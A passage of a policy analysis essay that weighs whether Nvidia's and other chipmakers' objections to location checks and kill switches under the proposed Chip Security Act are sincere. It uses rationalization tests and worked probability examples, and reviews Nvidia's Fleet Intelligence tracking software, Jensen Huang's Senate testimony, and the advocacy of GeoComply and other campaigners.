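| Would it object if its sales were unaffected? | It ignores an equally risky rule that would cost it nothing | It had no reason to study that rule |

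Changes to a bill make some of these tests easier to apply. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether a person would stay just as confident if the stated justification were unavailable. If lawmakers remove the feature a company said it objected to, a sincere company should soften its position or explain what is still wrong. A company that moves straight to a new argument with the same confidence looks more as if it had settled on its conclusion first.

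People who rationalize often change their standards to suit the case. In a 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, participants assessed college applicants. Those who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to call test scores more important than grades when a Black applicant had low scores and excellent grades. When a Black applicant had high scores and mediocre grades, they tended to call grades more important. Either standard would have seemed reasonable to someone who saw only one case. Outsiders need to compare what a company says about several features that carry similar risks to detect the same pattern.

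If a company keeps to a principle even when it loses something by doing so, that is good evidence that its objection is sincere, because an insincere company has little reason to accept the loss. Refusing a contract it was about to lose anyway doesn't count, because the company gives up nothing.

Nobody can directly observe what a company would say if its sales were unaffected, but Kunda's caffeine experiment suggests comparing people who have similar knowledge and different stakes. If security engineers who earn nothing from chipmakers raise the same objection after studying the same design, the objection probably does not depend on sales. This test does not work for the argument that the United States would lose foreign customers under a mandate. Because that argument is about lost sales, a company could make it sincerely and still drop it if its sales were safe.

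Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that their tests are signs of rationalization and do not define it. They also point out that accusing someone of rationalizing can be a convenient excuse for ignoring their argument. Anyone who applies the six tests to chipmakers should therefore also apply them to the companies and campaigners who support a mandate.

### How much a failed test proves

A sign is evidence of insincerity only if it is more common among insincere companies than among sincere ones. If 95% of chipmakers that truly think a mandate is dangerous would oppose it, and so would 95% of those that care only about sales, then a company's opposition doesn't help us tell which kind it is.

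A failed test can be more informative. Imagine 100 companies, half of them sincere and half insincere, and a test that 30% of the sincere and 70% of the insincere would fail. Fifteen sincere companies and 35 insincere ones fail it. A company that fails therefore has a 35 in 50, or 70%, chance of being insincere. The same calculation in terms of odds is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of insincere companies with the sign ÷ share of sincere companies with it)

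Here the odds before are 1 to 1, and 70% ÷ 30% is about 2.3, so the odds after are about 2.3 to 1, which is again a probability of 70%. The next table compares three kinds of evidence, each starting from even odds. All the percentages are invented.

| Evidence | Sincere companies that show it | Insincere companies that show it | Chance of insincerity if outsiders find it | Chance if they do not |
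|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing the mandate | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Failing one test | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| A memo telling staff to find a rationale | 2% | 20% | 91% | 45% |

A memo like the one in the table would be strong evidence, but not finding one means little, because most insincere companies would not write one or would keep it private.

The result also depends on the initial estimate. If a reader had good reason to think that only 20% of such companies were insincere, the same failed test would raise the figure to about 37%. Two failed tests would raise the figure from 50% to about 84%, but only if the failures were independent. If one careless press officer caused both, the second would add nothing and the figure would stay at 70%.

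Even strong evidence that a company is insincere does not show that its claim is false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chip has a serious flaw. A sincere company would warn of a flaw 80% of the time if the chip had one and 10% of the time if it did not, while an insincere company would give the warning 90% of the time in either case. A warning from a company known to be sincere raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to 89%. If there is a 70% chance that the company is insincere, the same warning raises it only to 57%. If the company is certainly insincere, the chance stays at 50% because the warning carries no information. The reader then needs evidence from someone else, and an independent test of the chip would tell the reader more than further investigation of the company's motives.

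## What the chipmakers' and the proponents' conduct shows

Until someone publishes such a test, a company's conduct is some of the best evidence of whether it means what it says about its chips. Nvidia's conduct has changed considerably since August 2025, when its security chief, David Reber, wrote against kill switches and backdoors. The company has since built software that estimates where its chips are, and now requires some customers to use it. The firms and campaigners who support the Chip Security Act also have interests, so the six tests apply to them too.

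### From optional to compulsory tracking

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that data centres could choose to install. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Nvidia had already demonstrated its location feature in private (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, republished by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard). Nvidia presented the product as a way to manage large numbers of chips and would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* describes it as doing the same job as the hardware tracking Nvidia had opposed.

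Eleven months later, on 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners.

On 12 November MIT Technology Review published an interview with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act. Foster said that when he raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", as Bot Mutiny quotes him. He added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account, so the account rests on Foster's word.

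On 30 November Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that products were where they should be. A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

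Nvidia was under heavy political pressure by then. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, the importer whose purchases Kondi examined, and the press had reported Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. House members questioned Huang in private the day after the announcement.

### What Huang told the Senate

At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose the company had declined to discuss a year earlier. He did not object to location checks in his written statement, though he wrote that no company can stop smuggling alone. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

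Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, told Huang he hoped Huang would be "full throated" in supporting export control bills that several senators wanted in the defence bill. Scott then changed the subject and Huang did not answer, according to the partial transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of successfully lobbying against chip provisions in the previous year's defence bill. She did not name the provisions, so her accusation is not evidence that he lobbied against location checks.

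Huang testified that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the chips there with those it had shipped, and found no evidence of diversion, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript of the second hour. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because of concerns that arose during inspections. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports Huang as saying that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's staff examine some of the boxes. Huang also said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, but the episode shows that inspectors learn little when the owner decides which boxes to open.

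The next day Nvidia described a framework that requires chip identities and locations to be verifiable, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026). This is close to the Act's central idea, although Nvidia did not endorse the Act.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who sees it

Besides estimating location, Fleet Intelligence shows a customer all its GPUs across different sites, monitors their health and checks cryptographically that nobody has altered them, according to Martin. The location estimate relies on reply times and on the chip's confidential computing features, which protect data during processing and let the chip prove its identity.

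The customer sees the results, and so does Nvidia to the extent that its servers process them. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", which suggests that BIS officials see the results when they ask. Nvidia has not announced a live feed to the government.

A data centre's own staff install the agent, so they can presumably remove it too. Nothing in Nvidia's description suggests that the chips would then stop working. But a foreign neocloud that removed the agent would now break Nvidia's terms. Nvidia did not announce a penalty, but it could refuse further sales or withdraw partner status.

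A law would differ from this arrangement mainly in who holds the power.

| | Nvidia's requirement | Ping-based checks under the June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | Nvidia | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Who must comply | Neoclouds outside the United States | Exporters of covered data-centre chips, unless they use another accepted method |
| Who runs the servers | Nvidia | Undecided; possibly a chipmaker or a third party |
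| Who learns of a suspicious result | Nvidia and the customer, and BIS in an audit | Whoever runs the check, and BIS if the Secretary requires reports |
| Likely result of refusing | Loss of supply or partner status | A refused licence or an investigation |
| Who can relax the terms | Nvidia, at any time | The Secretary, within limits, or Congress |

Nvidia's programme still covers only 100,000 GPUs, fewer than a quarter of the about 450,000 that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. It also leaves out universities, ordinary companies and other foreign buyers that are not neoclouds.

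### Consent as a condition of supply

Nvidia can require Fleet Intelligence and still oppose kill switches and the permanent hardware controls that Reber objected to. Fleet Intelligence is software, its code is public, and Nvidia describes no way for it to stop a chip. But Reber also objected to controls that work without the user's consent, and a neocloud in Jakarta must now use Fleet Intelligence if it wants Nvidia's chips.

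Whether such a company's agreement counts as consent depends on its alternatives. It knows the terms before it buys, unlike the victim of a secret backdoor. But Nvidia's most capable chips have few close substitutes, and buyers already compete for them. A neocloud that has built its business on Nvidia's hardware is even less free to refuse than one placing its first order. One reseller's reaction shows how the need for chips can push a company to agree. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use the tool would help get its customers approved for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

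If this counts as consent, a published law requiring the same software for new exports would also allow consent, because a foreign buyer would know the terms and could buy elsewhere. If it does not, Nvidia's programme has the fault that Reber criticized. Nvidia could reply that a government is more dangerous than a supplier because it can punish refusal and later demand more. That is a serious argument about abuse of power, but the buyer's consent is equally limited in both cases.

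### Nvidia and the six tests

Nvidia has only sometimes addressed the actual proposal. Reber attacked kill switches, which a critic would call the easier target, when the Act's main requirement was location verification. A July 2025 redraft had already made clear that the Act did not direct anyone to require a kill switch.

In fairness to Nvidia, it had good reason to expect that some supporters of location checks would ask for more. The original bill called for a study of ways to change how diverted chips function, and officials were considering changes to the chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quotes a senior official that August on "the types of software or physical changes you could make". Foster had also planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.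 Newsroom America reports that in the new year he intends to propose licences for operating advanced GPUs. If those licences work as in his earlier plan, a chip without one will not start. Even so, Reber could have said that location checks and kill switches are separable, and he did not.

The industry's objections look weaker when compared with Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software. The trade associations warned in July 2025 that hurried security features could introduce vulnerabilities, and critics of the Act worry about chips that "call home" to a server. Fleet Intelligence connects to a server and collects far more data than a location check needs. In Nvidia's defense, it had time to design the software, published the code and kept the agent out of the firmware. Those are good reasons to prefer Nvidia's design to a rushed one, but the June 2026 amendment would accept a software check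 with the same safeguards.

Nvidia's past conduct also bears on its objection to kill switches. In 2021 it limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, so it has restricted what owners can do with their chips for its own reasons. But a built-in limit on one kind of work is much less dangerous than the power to disable any chip remotely. The mining limit therefore slightly weakens Nvidia's argument about owners' control but doesn't weaken its security argument.

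Nvidia has gone furthest in naming a design it would accept, since it has built one. But Nvidia also controls that design, which may invite suspicion. It writes the software, runs the servers and chooses which customers must comply, so it would often be the first to learn that its chips had gone missing. The SIA, Nvidia's trade association, has offered to work with Congress on other approaches but has not described one, perhaps because it fears that lawmakers would treat any suggestion as a minimum.

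If Foster's account is right, Nvidia's staff were telling him privately that they could of course meet the Act's requirements, while the company let its trade association, the SIA, give a different impression in public. In March 2026, three months after Nvidia announced its own tool, the SIA called on-chip mandates "untested, and potentially infeasible".

Several innocent explanations are possible. The SIA speaks for many firms, some of which may find the work harder than Nvidia does. It was also criticizing "on-chip mechanisms", while the Act would accept audits and company statements, so Nvidia's staff may have meant only that the company could comply in some way. Foster also has a stake in the debate, because he wants stricter rules than the Act contains, but his account is still plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification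 was "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since deployed it. Even if Foster misremembers the conversation, the SIA's statement gave lawmakers a poor idea of what Nvidia, its best-known member, could do.

There is little evidence that Nvidia has kept to a principle when doing so would hurt its business. Its stand against kill switches was good for business in August 2025, when it was trying to reassure Chinese customers. Its conduct in November 2026 is harder to interpret, because it imposed compulsory tracking even though the industry argues that this should drive foreign customers away. It also supports a law to authorize the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules, under which companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Nvidia may have put national security ahead of sales, or it may never have expected to lose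 many customers. But a company under investigation would probably have made the same announcements whatever it believed, so outsiders can infer little about its sincerity from them.

Whether Nvidia would still object if its sales were unaffected depends on the feature. Researchers who study remote disabling, some of whom want it, acknowledge that thieves might steal the keys and governments might abuse the power. They have no chip sales to protect, so this objection does not depend on Nvidia's revenue. The objection to location checks has less independent support. The warnings in *Keys Under Doormats*, for example, mainly concern access to content, and many of the critics who apply the security argument to location checks have ties to the industry.

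The weak results on like cases and on private statements both come largely from the same evidence, that Nvidia built location software while its trade association was calling location mandates untested. They should not count as two separate signs of insincerity.

### A verdict on each objection

Nvidia's security objection to kill switches is probably sincere. The company has been consistent about it, and its own tool stays within the limits Nvidia set. Nobody knows how Nvidia would behave if accepting a kill switch were the only way to keep a large market.

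The security objection to location checks is now unconvincing when it comes from Nvidia. A flaw in Fleet Intelligence could expose customers just as a flaw in a government-mandated check could, and Nvidia has accepted that risk for more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia could still sincerely object to a rule that demanded new firmware on a short deadline. The June amendment gives the Commerce Department a year and does not direct it to require hardware changes.

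Fear of losing foreign customers is probably the main reason for the chipmakers' caution. They have every reason to believe they would lose some, and Nvidia tells investors much the same thing as the trade groups tell Congress. The size of the predicted loss is more doubtful. Nvidia now requires the customers most likely to resent a tracking tool to use one, and Rudometkin complained to Martin about delays and new licensing rules but did not object to the tool. His reaction is weak evidence, since he is one American executive who wants his customers' orders approved. Most likely, the objection is sincere and the forecasts are exaggerated, as tends to happen with motivated reasoning.

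The industry says less about government abuse than about security or trust, so there is less conduct to judge. Foster's planned bill makes the fear of remote disabling more reasonable, and it gives Nvidia a reason other than the risk of hacking to resist location checks. If that is Nvidia's reason, the company would be more candid if it said that it can accept location checks but wants a firm ban on remote disabling. Huang did not ask for such a ban in his written testimony, and Nvidia did not ask for one in its announcement of 30 November.

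Of the objections, the claim that location checks are infeasible or useless has held up worst, because Nvidia has deployed a check, promotes it as a way to detect smuggling and plans to require it more widely. It is less clear whether the check would catch a capable smuggler, and the critics may sincerely doubt it. In his opening statement, Scott mentioned Chinese developers who reportedly remotely use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which no location check would detect (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But the Megaspeed inspections count against relying on physical inspections instead. Staff can steer an inspector away from a box, while a missing or late reply from the chips inside it would at least show Nvidia where to look.

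### AMD and Intel

According to CSIS, AMD and Intel, the other large American chip designers, took no public position on the original bill, so there is much less conduct to judge. Intel helped found the Cybersecurity Coalition, but the letter the coalition signed is weak evidence of what any one member believes.

AMD's and Intel's interests may also differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia already has landmark servers, and a rule that required every chipmaker to build them would cost a smaller seller more per chip. AMD and Intel could therefore have a stronger commercial reason than Nvidia to oppose a mandate, and a better case for needing more time. Nvidia might come to favour a rule modelled on Fleet Intelligence. Its support would then resemble the industry support for costly regulation that surprised Bruce Yandle, and would be a reason to check whether the rule shut out competitors' designs.

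### Companies that sell verification or compete for chips

GeoComply, which sells location technology, stands to gain from the Act more directly than most chipmakers stand to lose. In a paper published with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, GeoComply predicts that location verification would be the "primary monitoring technique" under the Act, even though exporters could choose inspections. GeoComply gives up nothing by supporting the bill, so its support is no better evidence of sincerity than a chipmaker's opposition.

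GeoComply's paper describes the basic method accurately and says that indirect cable routes and congestion can make a chip look further away than it is. But it understates the risk of evasion. It calls the chip's private key "unextractable" and says nobody can make a chip look closer than it is. The second claim holds only if the key stays inside the chip and the operator does not subtract too much processing time. The paper also omits the simplest evasion, keeping the chip offline. These omissions all favour the product, though a short policy paper has to leave something out.

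However, the case for pings does not depend on GeoComply. Researchers at CSET and IAPS also concluded that the method can work, and they discussed its weaknesses at length. Their independent support strengthens the case for pings, just as independent agreement with Nvidia strengthens its case against kill switches.

American AI developers have a less obvious interest. If fewer chips reach China, their Chinese competitors will have less computing power, and American buyers may be able to get more chips for themselves. Senator Chris Van Hollen raised the second point at the hearing when he asked why Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed while American companies wanted the same chips. Huang replied that America is a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. An AI developer that supports location checks on security grounds may well be sincere. One useful comparison is how it responds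 to safety rules that raise its own costs. A developer that backed strict controls on chips abroad but fought comparable controls on its own models would need to explain the difference.

### Campaigners who understate the limits

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund does not sell chips, but advocates can also favour evidence that suits their cause, and it does not always describe the proposal accurately. It overstates the clause on kill switches. It also says that companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That was true of the 2025 texts, but the March 2026 version would have required a report whenever a check could not rule out diversion.

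The Fund's reassurances to customers also conflict with its promises to lawmakers. It says the location software would be "controlled by the chip's owner", and elsewhere that with verification, "China loses its smuggling pipeline". But a smuggler who owns the chips could switch the software off. Regulators could investigate chips that stopped reporting, but then the system's value would come from those investigations, which the Fund hardly discusses. Critics of the Act make similarly conflicting claims when they call the checks both easy to evade and dangerously revealing.

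The Fund is more convincing when it complains that the trade associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. Nvidia's 100,000 GPUs have partly settled that point in the Fund's favour. But the Fund also suggests that companies resist because they profit from smuggled chips, quoting David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who said that companies "turn a blind eye". That motive would be a reason to check the companies' claims, but it cannot show that the claims are false.

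Unlike many participants on both sides, Foster is open about his aims, and he says he wants more than location checks. This is awkward for campaigners who tell foreign customers that the Act's supporters do not want kill switches, because he supports the Act and may soon propose something that works like one.
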